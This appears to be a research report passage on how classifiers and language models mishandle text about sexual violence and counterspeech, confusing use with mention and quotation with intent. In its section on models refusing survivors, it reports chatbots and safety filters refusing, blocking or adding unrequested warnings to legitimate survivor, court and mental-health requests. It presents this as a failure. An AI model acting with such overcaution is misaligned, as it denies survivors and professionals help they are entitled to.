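The same study found mixed results on real speech. Only one of the 200-word passages that raters found civil or borderline scored above 0.5, which suggests that longer texts often dilute the effect of a single word. Perspective did worse on shorter stretches of speech, flagging an average of 1.4 speaking turns in each PBS programme, while a human reader picked out 0.3 as uncivil. The tests predate the new model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022, which may behave differently.

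In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) moved from templates to real comments and proposed measures that don't require a threshold, because the choice of threshold can change the results drastically. A similar test for sexual violence would need many real passages, including testimony like that of Virginia Roberts, which Hede and colleagues quote from PBS. She describes being sexually abused and then "lent out to politicians and to academics", and asks how anyone so "disgusting, evil, decrepit" reached a position of power. "Sexual" and "intercourse", which she also uses, are on the first list of words that mislead Perspective, and "abuse", "evil" and "decrepit" are on the second. Hede and colleagues counted "disgusting" as offensive in itself, although Roberts used it to condemn the men who abused her.

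## Condemning, quoting and reporting violence: what classifiers miss about the speaker's intent

Virginia Roberts described sexual abuse in order to condemn it, but an abuser could use several of the same words to boast. A classifier that relies on word associations can't tell the two apart, because they differ in how the speaker relates to the words and to the acts they describe.

### Use, mention and stance

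Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Quotation is also a form of mention. The test sentence about the text message quotes the words "I'll rape you if you leave", so its writer mentions a threat without making one.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply the use-mention distinction to moderation. They define mention as repeating someone else's words or discussing words as words. Neither requires quotation marks, which people often leave out online.

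Many harmless texts about rape don't mention anything in this sense. A survivor who writes "He held me down and raped me" uses "raped" with its ordinary meaning. The sentence "a rape victim should not be the one to blame" also uses "rape" to name the crime, although it alludes to an accusation others make. These texts are inoffensive because of the writer's stance, meaning their attitude to what they describe. In their constitution, Minder and colleagues also judge texts about sexual violence by stance.

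Stance is different from negation. "Blaming a rape victim is cowardly" rejects the blame without a "not", while "I'm not saying she deserved it, but she was drunk" contains a "not" and still blames her. Stance is also different from factual commitment, which is whether the writer presents a statement as true. A person who reports receiving a threat presents that as true without threatening anyone. The question "What did she expect?" blames the victim without asserting anything.

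| Text | Are the harmful words used or mentioned? | Stance towards the harm | Negation? | What the writer presents as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a victim | "Rape" is used, and an accusation is alluded to | Rejects blaming victims | Yes | Victims are not to blame |
| Quoted threat | The threat is mentioned | Unstated | No | He sent the message |
| Survivor's disclosure | Used | Unstated | No | The assault happened |
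| Threat | Used | Intends the harm | No | The speaker will do it if she leaves |

The writer's stance separates the threat from the other three texts, but two of the writers don't state theirs. Most readers would infer it easily, because people who describe being raped or threatened rarely approve of what happened. A classifier has to learn to make the same inference.

### Replies to hate speech

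The best-measured errors of this kind concern counterspeech, which answers or refutes harmful speech. Gligorić and colleagues tested models on two sets of paired texts. The first set pairs hateful claims with replies written by experts. In one pair, the first text claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. The second set pairs misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines with replies from social media users and recruited participants.

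The replies repeat much of the wording they oppose. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the original post averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and found that the original posts used the harmful language and the replies only mentioned it.

The researchers then ran several classifiers on the hateful statements and the replies. Their published percentages are consistent with a test of 90 hateful statements and 90 replies.

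| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

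Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 18 replies, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8. GPT-4 also missed fewer hateful statements, so its advantage can't come simply from flagging less. Perspective's insult score wrongly flagged only four replies but missed most of the hate speech, so a low false positive rate can be misleading. The rates are imprecise because there were so few replies, and GPT-4's false positive rate of 8.9 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

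To test whether confusing use with mention caused these errors, the researchers also asked the GPT models whether each text used or mentioned harmful language. GPT-4 misclassified 20 percent of the replies to hate speech as uses, but only 4 percent of the hateful statements as mentions. Across the replies to hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of those it had mistaken for uses and 4.5 percent of those it had recognised as mentions.

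Most of that gap comes from the vaccine replies. For hate speech alone, GPT-4's rates were 12.5 and 6.9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. GPT-3.5 Instruct had a much clearer gap for hate speech, at 53 and 10 percent. Even a clear gap doesn't prove that one mistake caused the other, because a confusing reply might cause both.

Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged two of the seven that contained quotation marks and six of the 83 that didn't. Seven replies are too few to establish a pattern, but Gligorić and colleagues plausibly suggest that such replies are harder to classify because people use quotation marks to distance themselves from especially severe language. If so, a classifier may be more likely to flag a survivor who quotes a threat word for word than one who paraphrases it.

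The rates also varied with the group under attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of replies defending Jewish people, 4.8 percent of those defending Muslims and 1.2 percent of those defending women. The replies defending women are the closest to talk about sexual violence, but hatred of women covers much more than rape, so the low rate is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would treat survivors' posts.

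Among the vaccine replies, the models did better on those with blunt words such as "fake" and "lying" than on polite corrections. They could therefore misclassify the survivor's disclosure, which describes an assault but contains no words condemning it.

### Telling the model about use and mention

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing the prompt. In the fullest version, they defined use and mention, explained that quoting or paraphrasing hate speech to answer it is not hateful, gave worked examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4's false positive rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80 to 77.6 percent.

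On vaccine misinformation, GPT-4's false positive rate fell from 10.2 to 4.2 percent, and the share of misinformation it caught fell from 92 to 89.6 percent. Shorter prompts helped less, with a false positive rate on replies to hate speech of 5.4 percent for the instruction alone and 5 percent for the examples alone. Detection of vaccine misinformation fell more with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full prompt cut its false positives by 73 percent, but it also caught 27 percent less misinformation.

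These gains may not carry over to survivors. One example in the prompt, which calls it "incredibly ignorant" to claim that gay people are a burden to society, closely resembles the replies in the test. The instruction exempts mentions "when debunking", but a woman who quotes a threatening text message isn't debunking anything. A prompt for her case would also need to cover testimony and reporting. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that an exemption for counterspeech could let through hateful posts that imitate it.

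These findings are now out of date as a guide to particular products, because Perspective is closing and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4. The underlying difficulty may remain, however, and a more recent study tests for it in a different way.

### Separating wording from intent

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked whether a model can apply one rule at a time. Most test datasets give a text a single label that mixes several grounds for objection, so a model can score well without knowing which ground applies. Their September 2026 study separates three:

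- Surface wording: the text contains sensitive expressions that are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- Harmful intent: the author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- Usable instructions: the text gives methods or details that somebody could imitate.

Existing datasets have no separate labels for these rules, so the researchers generated them with a method they call Diagnostic Evaluation of Content, or DECO. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, read each text and scored it from 0 to 10 on six factors, without seeing the three rules:

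- f1: how strong the sensitive wording is
- f2: how far the text concerns harm
- f3: how far the author supports, wants or encourages what the text describes
- f4: how far the text consists of steps or methods
- f5: how vivid and concrete the detail is
- f6: how far the author criticises, questions or neutrally reports what the text describes

Formulas then turned the scores into labels. A text is unsafe for surface wording if f1 > 2. It is unsafe for harmful intent if f2 > 3, f3 > 3 and f3 − f6 > 2. It is unsafe for usable instructions if f2 > 3 and either f4 > 4 or f5 > 4.

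The subtraction in the second formula represents the author's stance. If an author shows strong support for violence (f3 = 8) and no distance from it (f6 = 0), the difference is 8 and the text is unsafe. If the author only reports the violence, f3 is low and f6 is high, so the text is safe even if its wording is strong. The next table applies the formulas to four of the test sentences, using invented scores.

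| Text | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | Surface wording | Harmful intent | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a victim | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Quoted threat | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Survivor's disclosure | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Threat | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

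With these scores, the intent formula classifies all four correctly. The instructions formula misclassifies the disclosure because it marks a text as unsafe for vivid detail about harm alone, even if nobody could use that detail as a method. The written rule exempts reports without imitable detail, but the formula omits f6, the factor for reporting. The surface formula has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues say the rule generally excludes quoted words, but f1 measures only how strong the words are.

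### What the models got wrong

The researchers gave each text to four models three times, once with each rule. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are proprietary, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which have downloadable weights. The texts came from four existing datasets. The results below are for 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, the dataset of news-site comments. Each cell shows accuracy (the share of verdicts that match the DECO label), then recall.

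| Model | Surface wording | Harmful intent | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% / 91% | 92% / 25% | 99% / 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% / 94% | 91% / 33% | 98% / 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% / 92% | 89% / 62% | 95% / 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% / 83% | 75% / 52% | 91% / 50% |

For surface wording, the models flagged nearly every comment that the formula marked unsafe, but also many that it marked safe. For harmful intent, Gemini was 92 percent accurate even though it missed three quarters of the hostile comments, because such comments are so rare that passing nearly everything produces a high accuracy. On the dataset's original mixed labels, Gemini and GPT-5.2 both had a recall of 92 percent, which did not reveal how often Gemini missed hostile intent.

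Recall for harmful intent varied widely across the other datasets. Gemini caught 16 percent of hostile texts in ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations with a chatbot, while GPT-5.2 caught 90 percent in a dataset from OpenAI.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's verdicts on the same text under two rules, one for wording and one for intent. The texts most relevant to survivors are those where the two labels differ, such as a harsh account by somebody who means no harm. On such texts in Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right 74 percent of the time, Gemini 72 percent and Qwen 42 percent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini could therefore often separate wording from intent. When the two labels agreed, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right only 46 percent of the time and Gemini 39 percent, probably because they flagged mild wording in harmless comments.

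Separating intent from instructions was harder for the models. When those labels differed, the models got both right in 25 to 31 percent of cases in Civil Comments and 6 to 17 percent in ToxicChat. Tossing a coin for each label would average 25 percent. Llama, for example, labeled "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" as providing usable instructions, although the question only asks for them.

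The study's appendix includes four harmless texts that at least one model flagged for surface wording. One is the saying "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", and another is a complaint that a *Fast and the Furious* film was "a load of shite". The researchers list quoted language among the things models over-flag, but none of the four texts contains a quoted threat or concerns sexual violence. The examples are better evidence that models over-flag mild swearing than that they over-flag quotation.

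Some of the missed hostile texts are debatable cases. In one, the writer complains about crime among Somali refugees in Canada and asks why the country would want more of them. The comment is plainly hostile, but the models' instructions defined harmful intent as endorsing or encouraging harmful behaviour, and opposing immigration arguably doesn't meet that definition. In another, the writer asks how to encourage a wife who wants to weigh more than 600 pounds.

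The labels also depend on the accuracy of GPT-4.1's scores. Five people with research backgrounds in language processing checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the DECO label 82 percent of the time for wording, 84 percent for intent and 98 percent for instructions. Pairs of human annotators agreed on intent only 71 percent of the time, so some of the models' apparent errors reflect real ambiguity. The broad pattern held when the researchers made the formulas stricter or looser. Newer models may do better.

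### Intent that the text doesn't reveal

Sometimes no reader could tell the writer's intent from the text alone. The reply "She had it coming" is a compliment under a story about a colleague's promotion, but it blames the victim under a report of a rape. A classifier that receives only the reply must give it the same score in both places.

Gligorić and colleagues' test had this limitation too, because its prompts included each reply but not the statement it answered. One reply reads "What do you mean by being forced fed? I haven't seen anything like this." It makes sense only as an answer to a claim that schools force Islam on children. Showing a classifier the parent comment might prevent some false positives, but it could also increase flags, since annotators in the earlier study judged more samples toxic when they could see the context.

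*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* argues that short texts are a poor guide to intent because intent is a state of mind. In its example, ToxicBERT, a Detoxify model, flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Most people would take this for a joke between housemates, but from a partner with a history of violence it could be a real threat. A reader would need to know about the relationship to tell which it was.

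Training data rarely supplies that knowledge. The same review examined 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive language. Fifteen gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation or information about the user, and 20 mentioned intent in the annotation instructions. Only three did both and also asked annotators to identify the target. A classifier trained on the remaining datasets learns from labels assigned by people who often had to guess what the writer meant, so giving it the whole thread later would only partly fix the problem.

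Platforms sometimes rely on writers to make their intent clear instead. According to the policy quoted in the review, Instagram may allow people to share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness, but asks them to "express [their] intent clearly". A survivor who posts a screenshot of a threat without comment hasn't stated her intent, although most of her friends would understand it.

However, more context exposes more of people's private conversations to annotators and takes longer to read. Annotators may also interpret the same background differently, which can reduce their agreement.

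### Language models that refuse survivors

A chatbot can make a similar mistake by refusing to help. The language model may decline, or a separate classifier may block the request or the answer, because it mistakes an account of abuse for a request for harmful material. Survivors already use these tools. Our Wave's *Are AI Tools Safe for Survivors?* cites a survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four were using AI chatbots. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a research review, notes that the first contact can determine whether a survivor gets timely care or gives up seeking it.

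A search found no measured refusal rate for first-person accounts of rape. The most direct evidence is a May 2025 complaint from Jack Darcy, an Australian developer whose software turned survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked these accounts even though he had set the filters to allow them. Users of InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, were reportedly told that their experiences were too explicit.

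The developer's forum post, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, describes survivors receiving refusals or boilerplate. Another user replied that Google intended the preview for testing, not for finished products. Google said it was aware of the report but gave no explanation at the time. The complaint shows that such refusals can happen but not how often, and Google has since released newer models.

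For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) selected 100 severe passages from Swiss Federal Supreme Court rulings, 89 of them about sexual offences or the abuse of children. They asked five models with downloadable weights to summarise or translate the passages in four languages, sending each of the 5,200 different requests three times.

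OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused 14.7 percent of the summaries and 7 percent of the translations. Llama 3.3 refused about 7 percent of each. The other three models almost never refused, but Google's Gemma 4 added a warning or caveat to 26.5 percent of its translations. Court staff could find these additions distracting or see them as an attempt to influence their view of the case. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings, so it is possible for a model to avoid both.

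Llama refused 13.6 percent of the passages when they were translated into French but only 1.9 percent of the same passages in German, a difference Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute to uneven safety training. In a follow-up test, a one-sentence instruction identifying the user as a court halved Llama's refusals, which suggests that some resulted from missing information about why someone had sent the passage. Judges write in a formal style, so these rates may not apply to a survivor describing an assault in her own words.

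The closest evidence on survivors' own words comes from a study of gun violence. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, asked two Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived violent injuries. On average, the models refused 44 percent of requests. They often described the accounts as too graphic, and sometimes declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing violence against themselves. A racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker wasn't using it to insult anyone. The models date from 2024 and have only 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the 44 percent figure is a poor guide to how often the leading chatbots refuse.

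Models and moderation tools refuse or flag neutral text far less often. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service. The average rates of refusal or flagging ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. Some of the refusals were unrelated to the subject, since GPT models sometimes refused a page because of its length. But GPT-5 also refused to repeat an article on capital punishment in Indonesia because of its "graphic descriptions of violence".

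A classifier can flag a conversation about suicide even when the model doesn't refuse to help. *The Goldilocks Zone* put 30 suicide-related queries to several chatbots. ChatGPT gave supportive content in 29 of its answers, but 17 came with a notice that the exchange might violate its policies. A version of GPT-4 run by an institution gave supportive content in 27 and showed no notices. The notices therefore depended on how the provider had set up the service, and a person in distress could receive supportive advice along with a notice that seemed to accuse them of breaking the rules.

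*Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested eight models on disclosures of suicidal thoughts from three datasets. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused between 20.9 and 28.4 percent of them, Llama 3.1 8B between 9.5 and 18.9 percent, and GPT-4o mini between 3.3 and 7 percent. The other five rarely refused. Answers could also be risky. On one set of Reddit posts, the study rated between 17.8 and 63.9 percent of responses risky, depending on the model. When the prompt labeled the message as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, models replied more often, but some of the risk shifted to inaccurate information.

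A system that can't tell what somebody means can also ask. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, one user wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. A clinician understood why a chatbot had refused to help find methamphetamine, but said that a clinician would try to find out what need lay behind the request.

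## What wrong flags do to posts and to the people who write them

A false positive can hide a harmless post, delete it or put a strike on its writer's account. How often this happens depends on the classifier's false positive rate for the kind of text people post. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones also depends on how rare offensive posts are.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a general platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 2 percent are offensive, and uses a classifier with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent. A survivors' forum uses the same classifier. Only 1 percent of the forum's posts are offensive, but its false positive rate is 30 percent because so many of its inoffensive posts contain words such as "rape".

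| | General platform | Survivors' forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offensive posts | 200 | 100 |
| Offensive posts flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Inoffensive posts flagged | 294 | 2,970 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 2.6% |

The last row is the classifier's precision. If b is the share of posts that are offensive, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

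The rarity of offensive posts explains less than half of the drop. If the forum had the platform's false positive rate of 3 percent, 21 percent of its flags would be right. The rest comes from the classifier's higher error rate on this subject.

A moderator on the forum would have to read 37 harmless posts for every offensive one. If the forum deleted flagged posts automatically, it would lose 2,970 harmless posts to remove 80 offensive ones. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.5 percent before the forum's flags were correct as often as the platform's.

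A writer's risk of being wrongly flagged at least once grows with every post. Someone who writes ten harmless posts has a 26 percent chance of at least one wrong flag when the false positive rate is 3 percent, and a 97 percent chance when it is 30 percent. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A survivor who always writes "rape" will repeatedly trigger the classifier's association with that word, while one who avoids the word may never trigger it.

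If the forum supplied 1 percent of the platform's posts, the platform's overall false positive rate would rise only from 3 to about 3.3 percent.

Harmful posts are rare on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 random posts from 2025 and found 27 of them, or 2.7 percent, unsafe. Bluesky's own service had labelled none of the other 973 posts and only six of the 27, a recall of 22 percent, though 27 posts are too few for a precise estimate. Wrong flags were rare partly because Bluesky flagged very little.

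The audit can't show how well a classifier labels text, because Bluesky's automatic labels come mainly from software that examines images. Moderators apply the label "rude" by hand, usually days after the post appears. When the researchers checked 112 of these labels, they agreed with only 51 percent. But the researchers read replies without the rest of the thread, which the moderators may have seen.

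### Audits of Twitch and five commercial services

Streamers on Twitch, a live video site, can use a tool called AutoMod to hold suspect chat messages until someone approves or rejects them. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used bots to send messages from four research datasets to private streams they had opened. With its discrimination filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22 percent of the hateful messages. About 90 percent of those it missed contained no swear words. When the researchers replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 of the missed messages, AutoMod blocked all 110.

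Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test whether Twitch's filter, AutoMod, applies that rule, researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences containing them. One sentence calls ISIS a terrorist organisation and urges people to learn about its dangers. AutoMod flagged 89.5 percent of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5 percent at its strictest.

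These figures don't show how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in ordinary chat, because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity and each one appears in several sentences, so a single bad association produces several errors. On the four ordinary datasets, AutoMod let through 84 percent of harmless messages. The rate was 98 percent on one set of machine-written statements and 59 percent on a set whose writers had tried to fool hate speech classifiers. The 89.5 percent is more comparable to the survivors' forum's rate than to the general platform's, because it covers harmless text containing a phrase the filter reacts to. The published examples concern gay people, terrorism and a swear word, so the rate for sentences about rape could be higher or lower.

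AutoMod also seems to assess each message separately. In one test it blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages. When Shukla and colleagues mixed all 100 with 100 harmless messages, it blocked the same 35. A survivor therefore couldn't avoid a flag by explaining herself in the previous message.

Many smaller sites buy moderation from large technology companies. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services in 2024 on four datasets. Half the texts in each dataset were hateful. The table gives the results for Civil Comments, the collection of comments from news sites, and HateXplain, a set of much shorter posts.

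| Service | Civil Comments: false positive rate | Civil Comments: recall | HateXplain: false positive rate | HateXplain: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 91.9% | 44.2% | 80.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 98.2% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 71.9% | 61.2% | 89.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 74.4% | 41.1% | 91.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 79.1% | 42.3% | 79.4% |

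Perspective's figures for Civil Comments almost match the invented figures for the general platform, and its false positive rate on HateXplain is well above the invented rate for the survivors' forum. A tenfold difference in false positive rates between two kinds of text is therefore realistic, although neither dataset consists of survivors' posts. On a site where 2 percent of comments were offensive and the rest resembled Civil Comments, about 33 percent of Perspective's flags and about 3 percent of Google's would be correct.

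Some of Google's errors may come from the threshold rather than the model. The researchers had to choose thresholds themselves and note that unsuitable ones probably caused some of the misclassification across the services. The harmless texts in such datasets are also harder to classify than average, because the people who build the datasets look for posts that resemble hate speech.

To find out which words led to the false positives, Hartmann and colleagues used a method called SHAP, which hides different combinations of words in a text and works out how much each word contributed from the changes in the score. For Google's service on HateXplain, the five words that contributed most were "tax", "christians", "gay", "slut" and "raped". "Violence" was among the top five for Microsoft's service on the same dataset, and "bullying" was among the top five for Google's on another dataset.

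This is the most direct evidence that a commercial service wrongly flagged real posts partly because they contained a word for sexual violence. But a ranking doesn't show how many posts were affected, and a word can rank high because it mattered a lot in only a few.

Two of the researchers also read 928 of the false positives. Between 6 and 9 percent were counterspeech, depending on the service. Plainly descriptive statements made up 35 percent of Google's errors and between 9 and 16 percent of the other services' errors. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how likely a given reply or news report is to be flagged. The two researchers thought that between 2 and 13 percent of the supposed false positives were hateful, so the rates in the table are slightly too high.

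### Wrong flags on stories and private conversations

Companies also use classifiers to check what language models write. If a novelist uses a chatbot to draft a scene, a false positive could block the scene before the novelist reads it. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five systems for such errors: Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They used comments, tweets, and plot summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or lower, or the television equivalent.

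Their measure of "speech suppression" divides the false positive rate for texts about one group by the rate for all texts. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. On the collection that included the plot summaries, OpenAI's service had an overall false positive rate of about 3 percent, but its ratio for texts about men was 5, which implies a rate of about 15 percent. Claude wrongly flagged about 8 percent of all the texts in this collection and 25 percent of those about men.

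Men aren't an obvious target of prejudice in classifiers, and the plots may explain the result. Films about men may contain more fights, in which case the ratio partly measures how the systems react to violence as a subject. The researchers read 50 texts per system that had wrongly received a flag or a high score, and violence featured in 24 to 32 of them for every system except Llama Guard.

The reasons for flags also differed by group. Several systems were more likely to flag texts about disability as self-harm, and texts about sexual orientation as sexual content. The benchmark doesn't measure sexual violence separately. Still, a plot summary that mentions a murder and a news report of a rape both describe violence without threatening anyone.

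Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has looked for false positives in real conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that groups conversations by topic without people reading them. For each group, they compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations with how concerning Claude rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. Groups with many flags but low concern ratings probably contained many false positives.

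The method turned up requests for help with résumés, programming questions about security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the classifiers flagged résumés because they contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to track people down. The game statistics list weapons, attacks and damage. In each case, the harmless text shares vocabulary with text the classifiers are supposed to catch.

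They don't report how often these errors occurred, and the method finds a false positive only when Claude recognises the conversation as harmless. If Claude also rated a survivor's account of abuse as concerning, the two figures would match and the error would go unnoticed. The absence of sexual violence from the published list is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers handled it well.

### Searching for "rape" on TikTok

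Most evidence about sexual violence itself comes from platforms' rules and filters. *Off-limits* (Matlach and Castillo, 2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and online harm, examined how TikTok treats the subject in four languages. Analysts typed "rape" and its translations into TikTok's search box, using a web browser without a TikTok account and software that made their computer appear to be in the United Kingdom, France, Germany or Hungary.

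| Search term | Apparent location | What TikTok did |
|---|---|---|
| "rape" (English) | United Kingdom, Germany | Blocked the search and linked to support for survivors |
| "rape" (English) | France, Hungary | Showed results |
| "Vergewaltigung" (German) | All four | Blocked the search, with a notice about its guidelines |
| "viol" (French) | All four | Showed results |
| "nemi erőszak" (Hungarian) | All four | Showed results, often unrelated to rape |

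In Germany, TikTok offered help to people who searched for the word in English, but told those who searched in German only that the word was associated with content that might break the rules. On phones, TikTok showed its support message in German, French or Hungarian when people searched for the English word, but the links led to English-language pages and British telephone numbers. Results also differed between phones and the browser in the same country.

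Matlach and Castillo conclude that TikTok wrongly restricts survivors and educators, whose content its guidelines allow, and also lets through searches that should bring up at least a warning. The first conclusion is well founded for searches, since a person looking for other survivors' accounts in German would find none, whatever those accounts contained. But the analysts didn't post anything, so the study can't show how often TikTok removes what survivors write. For evidence of removals, it relies on earlier research in which creators reported them and said they felt silenced.

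The evidence of missed abuse is also indirect. The French searches brought up content about rape without any notice, but the study doesn't count how much of it was abusive and how much was news or testimony. The search filter also appears closer to a list of forbidden words than to a classifier that processes whole sentences.

The number of moderators doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. TikTok reported 2,334 moderators for English, 837 for German, 650 for French and 47 for Hungarian. The small Hungarian team may explain why nobody had set up a filter for that language, but TikTok treated the German and French words in opposite ways even though those two teams are similar in size.

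### Substitute words

Many people who write about sexual violence online avoid naming it. In English they write "SA" for sexual assault, and "grape" or "r4p3" for rape. French users replace the word with a purple circle or a purple heart. In one French post that Matlach and Castillo reproduce, the emoji replaces "abused" in a line about the man who abused the writer.

They think overblocking is a likely cause. Creators say that platforms remove their posts or quietly show them to fewer people, and platforms deny quietly limiting who sees posts. Creators can rarely check this, so the spread of substitute words is better evidence of what people fear than of what the software does. Some people may also use these words out of habit or to spare other readers.

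The substitutes cause problems even if the fear is mistaken. Someone who searches for "rape" won't easily find a post that says "grape", and a reader who doesn't know the code may not understand a disclosure. The substitutes also don't work reliably. On one phone, TikTok blocked a search for "r@pe" but allowed "rap3", "r@p3" and the correct spelling.

Substitution could also strengthen the association between the original word and offensiveness that people are trying to avoid. In the earlier worked example, 48 of the 60 comments containing "rape" were offensive, or 80 percent. If six of the 12 people who wrote harmless comments switched to "grape" and the people who wrote threats did not, the share would rise to 48 out of 54, or 89 percent. But people who write threats also disguise words to get past filters, which could weaken the association. No measurement shows which effect is larger.

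### Two videos filmed on buses

Some of the damage comes from what a platform does after someone flags a post. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) concerns two videos that Meta's human reviewers removed.

A large Indian news organisation posted the first video to Facebook in November 2025. A woman on a bus films the man next to her as he tries to grope her, and she confronts him. The caption praises her reaction and calls attention to women's safety. A self-described journalist posted the second video to Instagram in Brazil that December. It shows a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes, and the text gives the bus route and the stop where he got off.

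Other users reported both videos. Reviewers removed the first for showing sexual touching without consent. They removed the second as a "creepshot", Meta's word for secretly taken sexual images that mock, sexualise or identify the person shown. Both accounts received a strike, and the Indian one also temporarily lost some features. Both owners appealed, but reviewers upheld the removals. Meta did not decide it had been wrong until the Oversight Board took up the cases. It then restored the videos with an age limit and a warning screen.

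When Meta puts a "Mark as Sensitive" screen on a post, Facebook and Instagram also automatically stop recommending it to other users. The Indian page had more than 1.1 million followers, but the video had only about 60 views when Meta took it down. The Brazilian one had more than 150,000. The Oversight Board accepted the age limit and the warning but rejected the block on recommendations, because people who post such videos want to reach the public and lawmakers.

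Nighat Dad, one of its members, adds in *Sexual Violence Awareness-Raising Posts Should Not Be Buried* that users can't appeal against the bar and may not even know about it. When a post stops spreading, its author may conclude that nobody cared, whereas they would at least know there was a decision to challenge if the post had been removed.

Human reviewers, not a text classifier, made these mistakes, and the posts were videos. The Indian video went through four rounds of human review and the Brazilian one through two, so people can also mistake a record of abuse for abuse.

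Meta's rules contributed to the errors. They allow footage of non-consensual sexual touching if someone shares it to raise awareness and without a "sensational context", but they don't define that phrase. In the Brazilian case, internal guidance required reviewers to remove footage of public masturbation that mocked, sexualised or identified the person shown, even if the post condemned him. Dad argues that more rounds of review wouldn't have helped unless the rules changed.

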